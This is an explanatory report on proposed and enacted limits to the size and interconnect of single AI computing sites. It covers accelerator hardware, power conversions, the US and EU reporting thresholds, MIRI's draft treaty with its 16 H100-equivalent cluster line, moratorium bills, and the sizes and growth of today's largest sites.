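# Limits on the size and interconnect of a single AI computing site

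## What is an AI computing site, and what would it mean to limit one?

An AI computing site is a data center, or a campus of several data center buildings, that houses large numbers of accelerators, which are processors such as GPUs and TPUs that do the arithmetic for artificial intelligence. The biggest sites now need as much electricity as a city. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, ranks New Carlisle first as of November 2026. Amazon runs the site for the AI company Anthropic, and its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), while the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

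A site limit sets a maximum for a single AI computing site. The limit may apply to the number of chips, computing speed, memory, electricity, land, or the capacity of the network that joins the chips. Proposed international agreements on AI have included such limits, some of which start at installations much smaller than a building.

What counts as one site is already disputed. Epoch AI's ranking treats a building or a whole campus as one data center. But Meta's Prometheus has more than one location, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that a search for one of them in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, also turned up Amazon and Microsoft data centers. Setting a numerical limit on site size would first require a rule for drawing site boundaries in places like this.

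### From the chip to the campus

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a system in wide use in 2026, is a good example of the hardware. Each tray holds four accelerators and two ordinary processors and works as one server. A rack holds 18 trays, or 72 accelerators, and needs up to 142 kilowatts (kW), according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*. A rack in a data center that does no AI work commonly uses about 10 kW, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI describes the previous NVIDIA model as a cabinet a little over two meters tall that takes up half a square meter of floor. An engineer giving a tour for Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) valued one closet-sized rack at about $1 million.

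Accelerators that share the fastest links form a pod. In NVIDIA's current systems, a pod is one rack. Google builds far larger pods. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that a single pod of the company's new training chips contains 9,600 of them.

Racks stand in rows, rows fill a hall, and one or more halls make a building. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the Fairwater site near Atlanta, where a rack draws about 140 kW and a row 1,360 kW, which implies nine or ten racks per row. The building has two stories because stacking the racks shortens the cables between them. Microsoft says the design can join hundreds of thousands of accelerators on one network.

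Almost all the electricity turns into heat. In each rack, liquid running through metal plates on the chips carries the heat to water, and the water releases it outdoors through chillers or cooling towers along the walls or on the roof. Power arrives through a substation, sometimes supplemented by gas turbines on the campus, and most sites keep rows of diesel generators for emergencies. At Atlanta, Microsoft left out on-site generation and battery backup for the accelerators because it considers the local grid reliable enough.

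IT power is the power that servers, network switches and storage need. Total site power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI calculates the total for a site full of NVIDIA's GB200 racks at peak operation by multiplying the power of the accelerators by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for switches and management machines, and by 1.4 for cooling and losses. The product is 2.44, so the accelerators account for only about 40% of the site's power. The last factor is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of total site power to IT power at full load. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, whose buildings are more efficient, and 1.4 for everyone else.

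Epoch AI counts 15.1 gigawatts of IT power capacity and 19.6 gigawatts of total power capacity across 96 sites. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. A limit written in megawatts could therefore apply to at least three quantities (IT capacity, total capacity or average consumption), and the loosest reading allows a much bigger site than the strictest.

### Three levels of interconnect

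Interconnect means the links that carry data between accelerators. It has three levels, and bandwidth per chip drops sharply from the first to the second.

Inside a pod, each GB300 accelerator can send 900 gigabytes per second to its neighbors and receive as much at the same time, over copper links in the rack. (NVIDIA adds the two directions together and advertises 1,800.)

Traffic across a site leaves the rack through network adapters and passes through switches. NVIDIA provides 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second for each accelerator on this network, a ninth of the speed inside the pod. The next generation, Vera Rubin, narrows the gap a little: NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes per second per accelerator within the rack and 0.45 outside it, counting both directions. Site networks can still have a very large total capacity. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*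 describes a Google network that links more than 134,000 chips in one data center and can carry 47 petabits (47 million gigabits) per second between one half of them and the other.

Data travels between sites over long-distance fiber. Few capacity figures are public, and the best one is from the top of the range. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) puts the capacity between a pair of its data center regions at 16 to 48 petabits per second, which equals the combined network adapter bandwidth of 20,000 to 60,000 GB300 accelerators. Most links between sites probably carry far less, but Meta's shows that a company can get high bandwidth over long distances if it pays for it.

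An operator cannot pay for a shorter delay between distant sites than the speed of light allows. Light in fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal takes 2.5 microseconds to cross a 500-meter building and 12.5 milliseconds, five thousand times as long, to get from Texas to New York.

### Training and inference

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. In each step of training, the accelerators process different pieces of data, or hold different slices of the model, and must combine their results before the next step can begin. A slow link leaves expensive chips idle. The largest runs split this one calculation over tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*. Developers have therefore wanted the chips in one place, on short cables. Microsoft names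 the speed of light as a bottleneck in its own designs. Epoch AI also notes that a network across several data centers has more points of failure, and that a company building in one location needs only one set of permits.

Inference runs the finished model for users. Requests are largely independent of each other, and a small group of accelerators can usually answer one alone. Distance adds little delay, because a signal takes 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while Epoch AI estimates that a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Inference can therefore be spread across many distant sites, while training, at least in its traditional form, cannot.

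Training and inference mostly don't need different buildings, so a limit on the size of a site would restrict both rather than training alone. Google now makes one chip for training and another for inference, but Vahdat notes that either chip can do both. Microsoft says its Fairwater sites handle reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation as well as the initial training of models. In the first two, the model spends much of its time producing output, which is inference.

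The practice of training in one place could change. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected it to remain the norm for two more years but called this "far from clear". That same month, Microsoft announced a dedicated fiber network linking its Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin, because the largest training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. How far such links would undermine a site limit is perhaps the biggest open problem with the idea.

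### Units, and what 100 MW can hold

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures an amount of work, such as the total that went into training a model, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures how fast the hardware works. A site limit can restrict only FLOP/s.

Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an NVIDIA accelerator that was the industry's standard a few years ago. One H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and drafters of treaty language have used that figure. Epoch AI instead uses the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion operations per second, because it believes that most leading developers now train in that format. Chip makers often advertise a "sparse" speed, which is twice the ordinary "dense" speed but applies only when the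 calculation can skip half of its numbers. A drafter who used the sparse speed by mistake would double the count. For example, NVIDIA lists a rack of GB200 chips at 360 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, or 5 quadrillion per chip, but that is the sparse speed, and the dense speed is half as high.

Now take a site with a total supply of 100 MW and fill it with GB300 racks.

- The rack's 142 kW, divided by 72, gives 1.97 kW for each accelerator with its share of the server.
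- Multiplying by 1.14 for the remaining IT equipment gives 2.25 kW.
- Multiplying by 1.4 for cooling and losses gives 3.15 kW, the full draw per accelerator.
- The 100 MW therefore support about 32,000 accelerators.
- Each runs at 2,500 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, by the specifications that the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis list, so the site reaches about 79 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations), or 80,000 H100-equivalents.

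A large cloud company with a peak PUE of 1.2 could fit about 37,000 accelerators under the same 100 MW limit. If the limit applied only to IT power, the company could fit about 44,000.

The choice of chip matters more. For Vera Rubin NVIDIA publishes its own conversion, which assumes a site built to the company's design:

| A 100 MW site | GB300 | Vera Rubin (NVIDIA's figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Power per accelerator, all included | 3.15 kW | 2.5 kW |
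| Accelerators | 32,000 | 40,000 |
| Dense 16-bit speed | 79 exaFLOP/s | 160 exaFLOP/s |
| H100-equivalents, 16-bit | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 8-bit | 80,000 | 350,000 |

The second column is a vendor's claim and the first a cautious estimate, so part of the gap may come from the method. Even so, one new generation of chips roughly doubles the 16-bit speed that fits under the same electricity limit. In the last two rows, the GB300 gives the same number of H100-equivalents in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. For Vera Rubin, the 8-bit count is more than double the 16-bit count, because NVIDIA has sped up the shorter formats much more than the 16-bit one. An "H100-equivalent" is therefore no longer a fixed unit for the newest chips.

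The total computation a site performs is its speed multiplied by its running time. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a leading 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The GB300 site would need 73 days to do that much computation at its full 16-bit speed. A real run would lose time to idle chips and slow links, but could recover some of it by using 8-bit numbers.

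### The case for limiting sites

A site limit restricts the hardware in one place, but not how long that hardware may run. It differs from a limit on one training run, which restricts the total FLOP used to train a model, regardless of where the chips are or how long they run. It also differs from a limit on a country's total chips, because a country under a site limit can keep adding chips as long as it spreads them over more sites.

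One reason to limit sites is that the strongest models have been trained on large clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, fast enough to keep up with training runs that grew four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI likewise says that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models. A limit would make training take longer. The Grok 4 run that takes 73 days on 100 MW would take two years on 10 MW, and a developer who has to wait two years for each attempt will fall behind or give up. However, the evidence from past training comes from companies that were free to build large sites, so it doesn't show that they needed them.

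The other reason is that large sites are hard to hide. Accelerators can be shipped in crates, and a training run leaves nothing to photograph, but a large site has rows of chillers, a substation and usually generators. Epoch AI's researchers identify all of these in commercial satellite images, so inspectors would have equipment to count before they were allowed in. Construction is also easy to notice, with about 3,000 people working on OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025.

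A lower limit on site size would be harder to enforce because smaller sites are harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 78%. The database is incomplete partly because Epoch AI looks for big sites first, and partly because it finds sites below 100 MW harder to discover. The two reasons for a site limit, slowing training and making violations easier to detect, therefore conflict. A low limit slows training more, but inspectors would have to find violators that look like any other building. One draft agreement begins monitoring at 16 H100-equivalents, which is less than a tenth of a single GB300 rack.

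## Which site limits have been proposed or written into law?

Readers can easily take the draft agreement's line at 16 H100-equivalents for a maximum size. It actually marks the point where monitoring begins, and a monitored cluster may be as large as its owner likes. Rules about the size of computing sites come in four kinds, and only a ceiling caps size:

- A reporting threshold makes the owners of large sites tell the government about them.
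- A monitoring threshold makes the owners of large sites accept inspectors, and outlaws any site of that size that inspectors do not watch.
- A ceiling outlaws every site above a certain size, even one full of inspectors.
- A ban on new sites stops construction.

Governments have so far set reporting thresholds, and legislators have proposed a ban on new sites. Only independent researchers appear to have proposed monitoring thresholds and ceilings for AI clusters.

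### Reporting thresholds

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed companies to report their largest computing clusters to the federal government, including each cluster's location and computing power. The order applied only to clusters whose machines were in a single data center, were connected by a network of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and were together capable of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

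That speed equals about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about half as many in 8-bit arithmetic. Few sites, if any, were that large in 2023. A company today could reach the threshold with 40,000 GB300 accelerators, which need about 126 MW. The average site in Epoch AI's database has a capacity of about 200 MW, so the threshold would now cover a fairly ordinary AI campus.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order, with reports due every quarter. The rule kept the 10²⁰ figure but raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s, which would have exempted clusters with slower links. The change would have made little difference to new clusters, since a single GB300 has a network connection of 800 Gbit/s. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

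Neither text limited what a company could build. A developer could have put a million accelerators in one data center and complied by reporting it. The reporting condition applied to a single data center, so a company with two buildings, each just under the threshold, did not have to report either one, even if a fast link joined them.

The 10²⁰ figure is still used, though the order is no longer in force. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives it as an example of the cluster speed at which closer scrutiny would begin under regulatory proposals.

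The European Union has a reporting threshold that covers AI sites almost two hundred times smaller than the American order did, though it adopted the threshold for a different purpose. Halligan, in *EU citizens protest the build-out of data centers*, quotes a news report on the Energy Efficiency Directive, under which data centers with at least 500 kW of computing power must report their energy and water use. Three GB300 racks and their network equipment draw a little less than that, so an AI site with four racks would have to report. An inspector could not learn from these reports what the chips are doing.

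### The covered chip cluster

The most detailed text with a threshold for cluster size is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft agreement with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections.

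The draft mainly restricts training runs. It prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires advance approval and the presence of inspectors for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule on clusters supports these limits by ensuring that large groups of chips operate only where inspectors can see them.

A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as networked if they meet any one of three tests:

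- They are physically in the same place.
- The links between their separate servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- Someone has networked them to work on a task together, at whatever speed.

Scher and colleagues give examples of groups of chips that exceed the limit. One is three servers in the same building with eight H100s each. Two such servers hold exactly 16 H100s and stay within the limit, but the third puts the group over it, even if no cable connects the three. The other examples are a GB200 rack, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a pod of 32 Google v6e TPUs, and every supercomputer.

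The threshold is very low for 2026 hardware. One tray of a GB300 rack, equal to about 10 H100s, could stay outside the system, but two trays in the same room could not.

The definition of an H100-equivalent gives two different counts for the newest chips. It sets the unit at either the H100's 16-bit speed or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,840. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The two measures agree for an H100, but by NVIDIA's figures three Vera Rubin chips would come to 12 or 26 H100-equivalents depending on the measure, so the drafters would have to choose one.

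Scher and colleagues set the 25 Gbit/s threshold above the speed of internet connections outside data centers, so that nobody forms a covered cluster just by having a home connection. They also wanted it low enough to make it hard to train one model across several groups of chips that each stay under the limit of 16. The threshold is very low for a data center, at one thirty-second of the speed of a single GB300's network connection.

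An operator who connects such groups at 10 Gbit/s would pass the bandwidth test but still break the rule, because the groups are working together. An inspector cannot find that violation by looking at a cable, because it depends on what the chips do. The third test is therefore the broadest of the three in law and probably the hardest to enforce.

### What happens above the line

Each state must keep its covered clusters in facilities it has declared. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, it must also hand over a register of those clusters that lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. States must update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed.

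None of these duties caps the size of a declared facility. A company with 500,000 accelerators in one building could retain private ownership of them all and use them to run existing models for its customers. The draft encourages larger sites, because states may not spread their chips over more sites than inspectors can cover, and the Coalition Technical Body can ask for further consolidation. The only size limit is on clusters outside the system, which may not exceed 16 H100-equivalents.

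Owners of small groups of chips may not combine or network them into a covered cluster, rotate them between locations to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. States would make reasonable efforts to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent to catch people who assemble a cluster from loose chips.

The head of the Coalition Technical Body could change the number 16 immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first have two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, so any lasting change would require both governments to agree.

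A version worded as a treaty accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. The treaty version defines a covered chip cluster the same way, and a note adds that 16 is twice the number the book calls clearly safe.

### Why 16, and the dispute over it

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the threshold at 16 H100s. An undeclared cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. They also think the small training runs still possible under the threshold probably pose minimal risk, as long as a ban on certain AI research is also in force.

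Their last reason for the limit is that smaller sites are harder to detect, which weighs against setting it lower. They consider data centers with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. The answer is unclear for 1,000 chips, and finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A limit of 16 chips falls well within that last range, and they expect it to be hard to enforce. They chose it partly because lower limits would be even less practical, but they accept that it may have to drop to 8.

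Given those doubts, they also consider phasing the rule in. States might declare and centralize sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and sites above 10,000 in the next thirty. Smaller sites would follow as intelligence services got better at finding them. But phasing the rule in would give states more time to hide chips.

One reader of the draft objected that a limit of 16 H100s is much too low. The largest training runs have used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 16 H100s at half their 16-bit speed would need about 1,980 years for one of them. Because the resulting models have not caused a catastrophe, this reader thinks it is enough to ensure that an undeclared cluster would need several decades to repeat such a run. Even if better algorithms cut the necessary computation tenfold, 64 H100s would still need about 50 years, so by this reasoning the limit could safely be four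 times as high. Another reader added that 16 H100s also do not have enough memory for such a run.

The drafters replied that most of the disagreement comes from the choice of target. They want to keep undeclared clusters from reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1/500 of 5 × 10²⁶. They also count in 8-bit arithmetic, where an H100 is twice as fast. On their assumptions, a cluster of 64 H100s would reach the prohibited level in six months.

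So the dispute is about whether 10²⁴ FLOP is the right threshold for concern. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more compute than this by mid-2025, some of which anyone can download. They defend the low figure by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that better algorithms will make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce more capable models in future than it does now.

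The draft relies on an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, the tenfold saving that the first reader allowed for would arrive in about two years. But a limit of 16 H100s would also have to fall to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two to give the same protection, and ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to be a concern. The drafters therefore insist on restricting research as well. A limit of 64 would be defensible if the research ban held, but even 16 would soon be too high if it failed.

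Other readers questioned the claim that the rule would barely affect consumers, because an H100 is much closer to a good gaming card than to an ordinary computer processor. One of the drafters agreed that the most powerful desktop cards often come within a factor of three of data center chips, and expected the agreement to cover them. About 48 such cards in one building would then count as a covered cluster. Very few hobbyists have that many, but a university department or an animation studio might.

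### Ceilings

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*, Al Ramiah and colleagues, most of them independent researchers, collect ways to stop training runs above a chosen amount of computation. One of these, which they call the fixed set, would prevent large clusters from forming. Regulators would cap either the bandwidth between chips or the number of GPUs that can communicate during a training run.

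They give no figure for either maximum. A data center could comply by using low-capacity cables or physically separating its pods, and inspectors would verify this through visits, cameras and cable inspections. Chip makers could also build the limit into the hardware, which would take longer but be harder to undo. They cite an estimate that the simpler measures need less than a year of further research.

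Al Ramiah and colleagues call the long-term value of their proposed limits "increasingly questionable" and recommend them only together with a measure that tracks or caps total computation over time. One reason is that researchers at Google DeepMind had shown that large-scale training could achieve comparable results with a hundredth of the bandwidth that developers previously needed. Another is that a developer could split a large run into many smaller tasks, each within the limit for one cluster.

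In their scheme, a cap on the computation that each chip may perform has the same weakness, since a developer can divide the work over more chips. They suggest limits on cluster size as one possible remedy. Each measure would have gaps without the other, and a developer who can split a run across undeclared clusters might evade both. A ceiling is probably not enough without a way to count total computation.

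Andrea Miotti's draft treaty would limit individual training runs rather than sites. Its main provision is a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation.

### Bans on new sites

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its stated purpose is to halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is also behind the bill. According to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026), the bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, but it reflects widespread anger about electricity prices, pollution and water use.

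A moratorium on construction is stricter than a ceiling because it stops small new sites as well as large ones. But it is looser if it doesn't cover equipment, because the owner of an existing building can then replace old chips with faster ones on the same power supply. Companies that already have large sites would also keep their advantage.

Norway has gone further in practice, though its aim is to protect its electricity grid. BNT News' *Страхове от изкуствения интелект* reported in November 2026 that the national grid operator had stopped accepting connection requests from new data centers until August 2027, while the government prepares a licensing system.

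The table compares these rules by converting their lines into GB300 accelerators, using 16-bit speed for the lines that set a computing speed.

| Text | Kind of rule | Line | In GB300s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Reporting | 10²⁰ operations per second, over 100 Gbit/s | 40,000 | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal | Reporting | 10²⁰ operations per second, over 300 Gbit/s | 40,000 | Never final |
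| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Reporting | 500 kW | About 220 | In force |
| MIRI draft and its treaty version | Monitoring | Over 16 H100-equivalents | 7 | Researchers' proposal |
| Fixed set, in Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ceiling | No figure | – | Researchers' proposal |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Ban on new sites | – | – | Introduced March 2026 |
| Norwegian grid pause | Temporary ban on new connections | – | – | Until August 2027 |

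The two thresholds set with dangerous AI in mind, the American one and MIRI's, differ by a factor of almost six thousand. The executive order was meant to let the government know who had the few largest clusters, while MIRI wants to monitor every cluster that could matter in the next couple of years. Negotiators would have to agree on one of these goals before they could discuss a number.

### Where governments and companies stand

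As of December 2026, no national law or international agreement appears to set a maximum size for AI computing sites out of concern about what AI trained there might do. Some planning authorities restrict the size of data centers, but they do so to limit the use of land, water and electricity.

The United States and China are discussing AI but, as far as the public record shows, not the size of computing sites. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements that both governments issued after their September summit. The governments agreed on a regular dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange planned for November, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Before the summit, Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* reported that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer,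 had excluded export controls on AI chips from the proposed talks. A limit on computing sites would require much more of both countries than a hotline, since each would have to restrict its own industry and let the other verify compliance.

The European Union is more willing than the United States to negotiate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU supports an initiative by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation, and President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November Brussels was looking toward a global agreement after the American midterm elections. An international monitoring body could one day keep a register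 of large clusters, but a limit on their size would need a separate decision.

The EU wants more data centers at home. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act because it considers the EU short of computing capacity. The act would create zones in which permits take no more than 12 months, as Legal 500's *Data Centres* (2026) explains. It would be odd for the Commission to argue for small sites abroad soon afterward, and nothing suggests that it plans to.

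The moratorium bill's prospects may have improved since Fortune predicted in March that it would fail. BNT News reported that Democrats had stepped up their demands for regulation after a convincing victory in the midterms. However, the bill expires at the end of this Congress, so Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have to reintroduce it in January 2027, and President Trump could still veto it.

No leading AI company is known to have asked for a limit on the size of its sites. Scher and colleagues quote the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on the danger of what they are building. They say companies that take the danger seriously face a collective action problem, because one that stops alone merely falls behind. Spending also suggests little interest in a limit. BNT News put expected investment in data centers and AI hardware at $700 billion for 2026.

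MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its proposed agreement soon. It proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. Under this approach, a duty to report large clusters would probably come long before any limit on them, but the United States abandoned its own plan for such a duty in January 2025.

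## How large are AI sites now, and how fast are they growing?

In late November 2026 Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, overtook New Carlisle as the largest AI site in operation. It belongs to SpaceXAI, as Elon Musk's xAI is now called. A few days earlier, Epoch AI still had it in second place with 946 MW of IT power. The newest estimates from Epoch AI give these five sites the most power:

| Operating site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents (8-bit) |
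|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The ranking of these sites by power is uncertain because Colossus 2 leads New Carlisle by a factor of only 1.2, and Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The ranking also depends on whether sites are compared by power or by computing speed. New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing speed, because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips there, which do fewer operations per watt than Abilene's NVIDIA B300s.

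These counts use a loose definition of a site. Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. It therefore lists two sites in Abilene, Oracle's and a Microsoft site under construction. Together they could reach about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2027. A treaty that defined sites by owner would also count them as two.

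### Under construction and announced

Epoch AI counts a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion. Of these sites, it expects Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin to become the largest, with 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW the same year, Stargate New Mexico 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion 1,632 MW. Colossus 2 should reach 1,531 MW in early 2027.

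Globaia (2026), which charts Epoch AI's data, shows 13.3 GW of IT power operating at 86 sites in early September. If all the construction at those sites is finished, they would reach 35.7 GW by about January 2029. Their computing speed would rise much more steeply than their power, from 13.9 million to 64 million H100-equivalents, because the later buildings will get newer chips.

Builders have met some of their dates and missed others. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and SpaceXAI slightly exceeded that. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Prometheus would reach 1 million by October, but the site had 770,000 in late November. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows the planned total for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, falling from 3.7 million to 2.3 million in a single revision.

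Announcements are a much weaker guide. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses above 100 MW announced since early 2021, not all of them for AI. North America accounted for 80% of the power proposed in 2025. Planned capacity can far exceed what has been built. In April 2026, the American sites in OpenAI's Stargate program had 0.3 GW in operation out of more than 9 GW projected for 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

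### Growth rates

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated growth rates from 57 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025 and were among the world's ten fastest at the time. The 16-bit speed of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), and their power needs doubled every year (interval 1.6 to 2.2). Speed grew because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year.

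The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, with about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. It probably covers government machines better than company ones, because governments publish more. The leading government and university systems grew 1.9-fold a year and the leading company systems 2.7-fold, so the missing company data may have lowered the measured overall rate.

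The largest sites of 2026 are ahead of both trends. In March 2025 the largest site was the first Colossus, with 200,000 chips and about 300 MW. At the study's growth rates, the largest site twenty months later would have about 920,000 H100-equivalents and 950 MW. Colossus 2 has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW. Its power figure excludes cooling, which the 300 MW included, so the comparable figure would be 1.5 to 1.7 GW.

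Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also reports faster growth. Since mid-2024, the record for speed at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months, or 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year. Part of the difference may come from the method, because a single-site record moves in bigger jumps than a trend across the top ten.

The power of the largest AI site may soon grow more slowly. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 4 GW by mid-2028, but the largest site known to be under construction will have 2.3 GW. However, construction of the largest site of 2028 may not have started yet, since a company can start late and catch up. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing at the Colossus 2 site, next to an existing building, to February 2025 and the first 239 MW to October of that year.

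### China and the Gulf

China's known sites are much smaller than the American ones, particularly in computing speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about a seventh of Colossus 2's power but only an eighteenth of its speed. According to Epoch AI's latest figures, Huawei's Wuhu site has 197 MW and 53,000 H100-equivalents. Envision's site in Ulanqab opened in November with 118 MW and 48,000 H100-equivalents. A limit in megawatts would therefore constrain China more than a limit in computing speed.

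These estimates are shaky. Epoch AI cut its figure for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents within a week because it revised which chips it thought the site used, though its power estimate barely changed. For Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, Epoch AI gave 130,000 in June, while Globaia's September copy listed 32,000. Only three of the 86 sites in that copy are Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* says this reflects what open sources can verify and shouldn't be read as a measure of what China has built. Some large Chinese sites may not be on any public list.

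In the Gulf, the main project is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. The latest observation of the site in Epoch AI's June table is from November 2025, when it had no computing capacity. The table projected 250,000 H100-equivalents for December 2026 and 2 million, more than Colossus 2 has now, for January 2028. The later date is especially doubtful. In April, Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. For now, the largest known site outside the United States is DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, which Epoch AI put at 473 MW.

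### What four candidate limits would catch

The table shows how many GB300 accelerators each of four possible limits would allow, at 3.15 kW per accelerator including cooling and losses. The limit of 10²⁰ operations per second has two rows because it allows twice as many chips when operations are counted in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit.

| Limit for one site | H100-equivalents | GB300s that fit | Total power | Known operating sites above it |
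|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 6 | 19 kW | All |
| 10²⁰ operations per second, 8-bit | 50,500 | 20,000 | 63 MW | 34 (June 2026) |
| 10²⁰ operations per second, 16-bit | 101,000 | 40,000 | 126 MW | About 24 (June 2026) |
| 100 MW | 80,000 | 32,000 | 100 MW | About 30 (June 2026) |
| 1 GW | 800,000 | 320,000 | 1 GW | 3 (November 2026) |

The June counts come from Epoch AI's site-by-site table, published that month. The 16-bit count assumes that every site's chips run half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. The 100 MW count is the roughest, because the table lists computing speed, not power. A site reaches 100 MW at anywhere from 50,000 to over 100,000 H100-equivalents, depending on its chips and cooling, so the true count is probably between 25 and 35.

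These counts are minimums, since Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. They are also out of date. More than 40 sites would now exceed the 8-bit version of 10²⁰ if we add newly discovered sites and assume that expansions due since June finished on time. The count for the 1 GW limit depends on whether it is measured in IT power or total power. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle exceed 1 GW in IT power alone, while Abilene exceeds it only when cooling is included.

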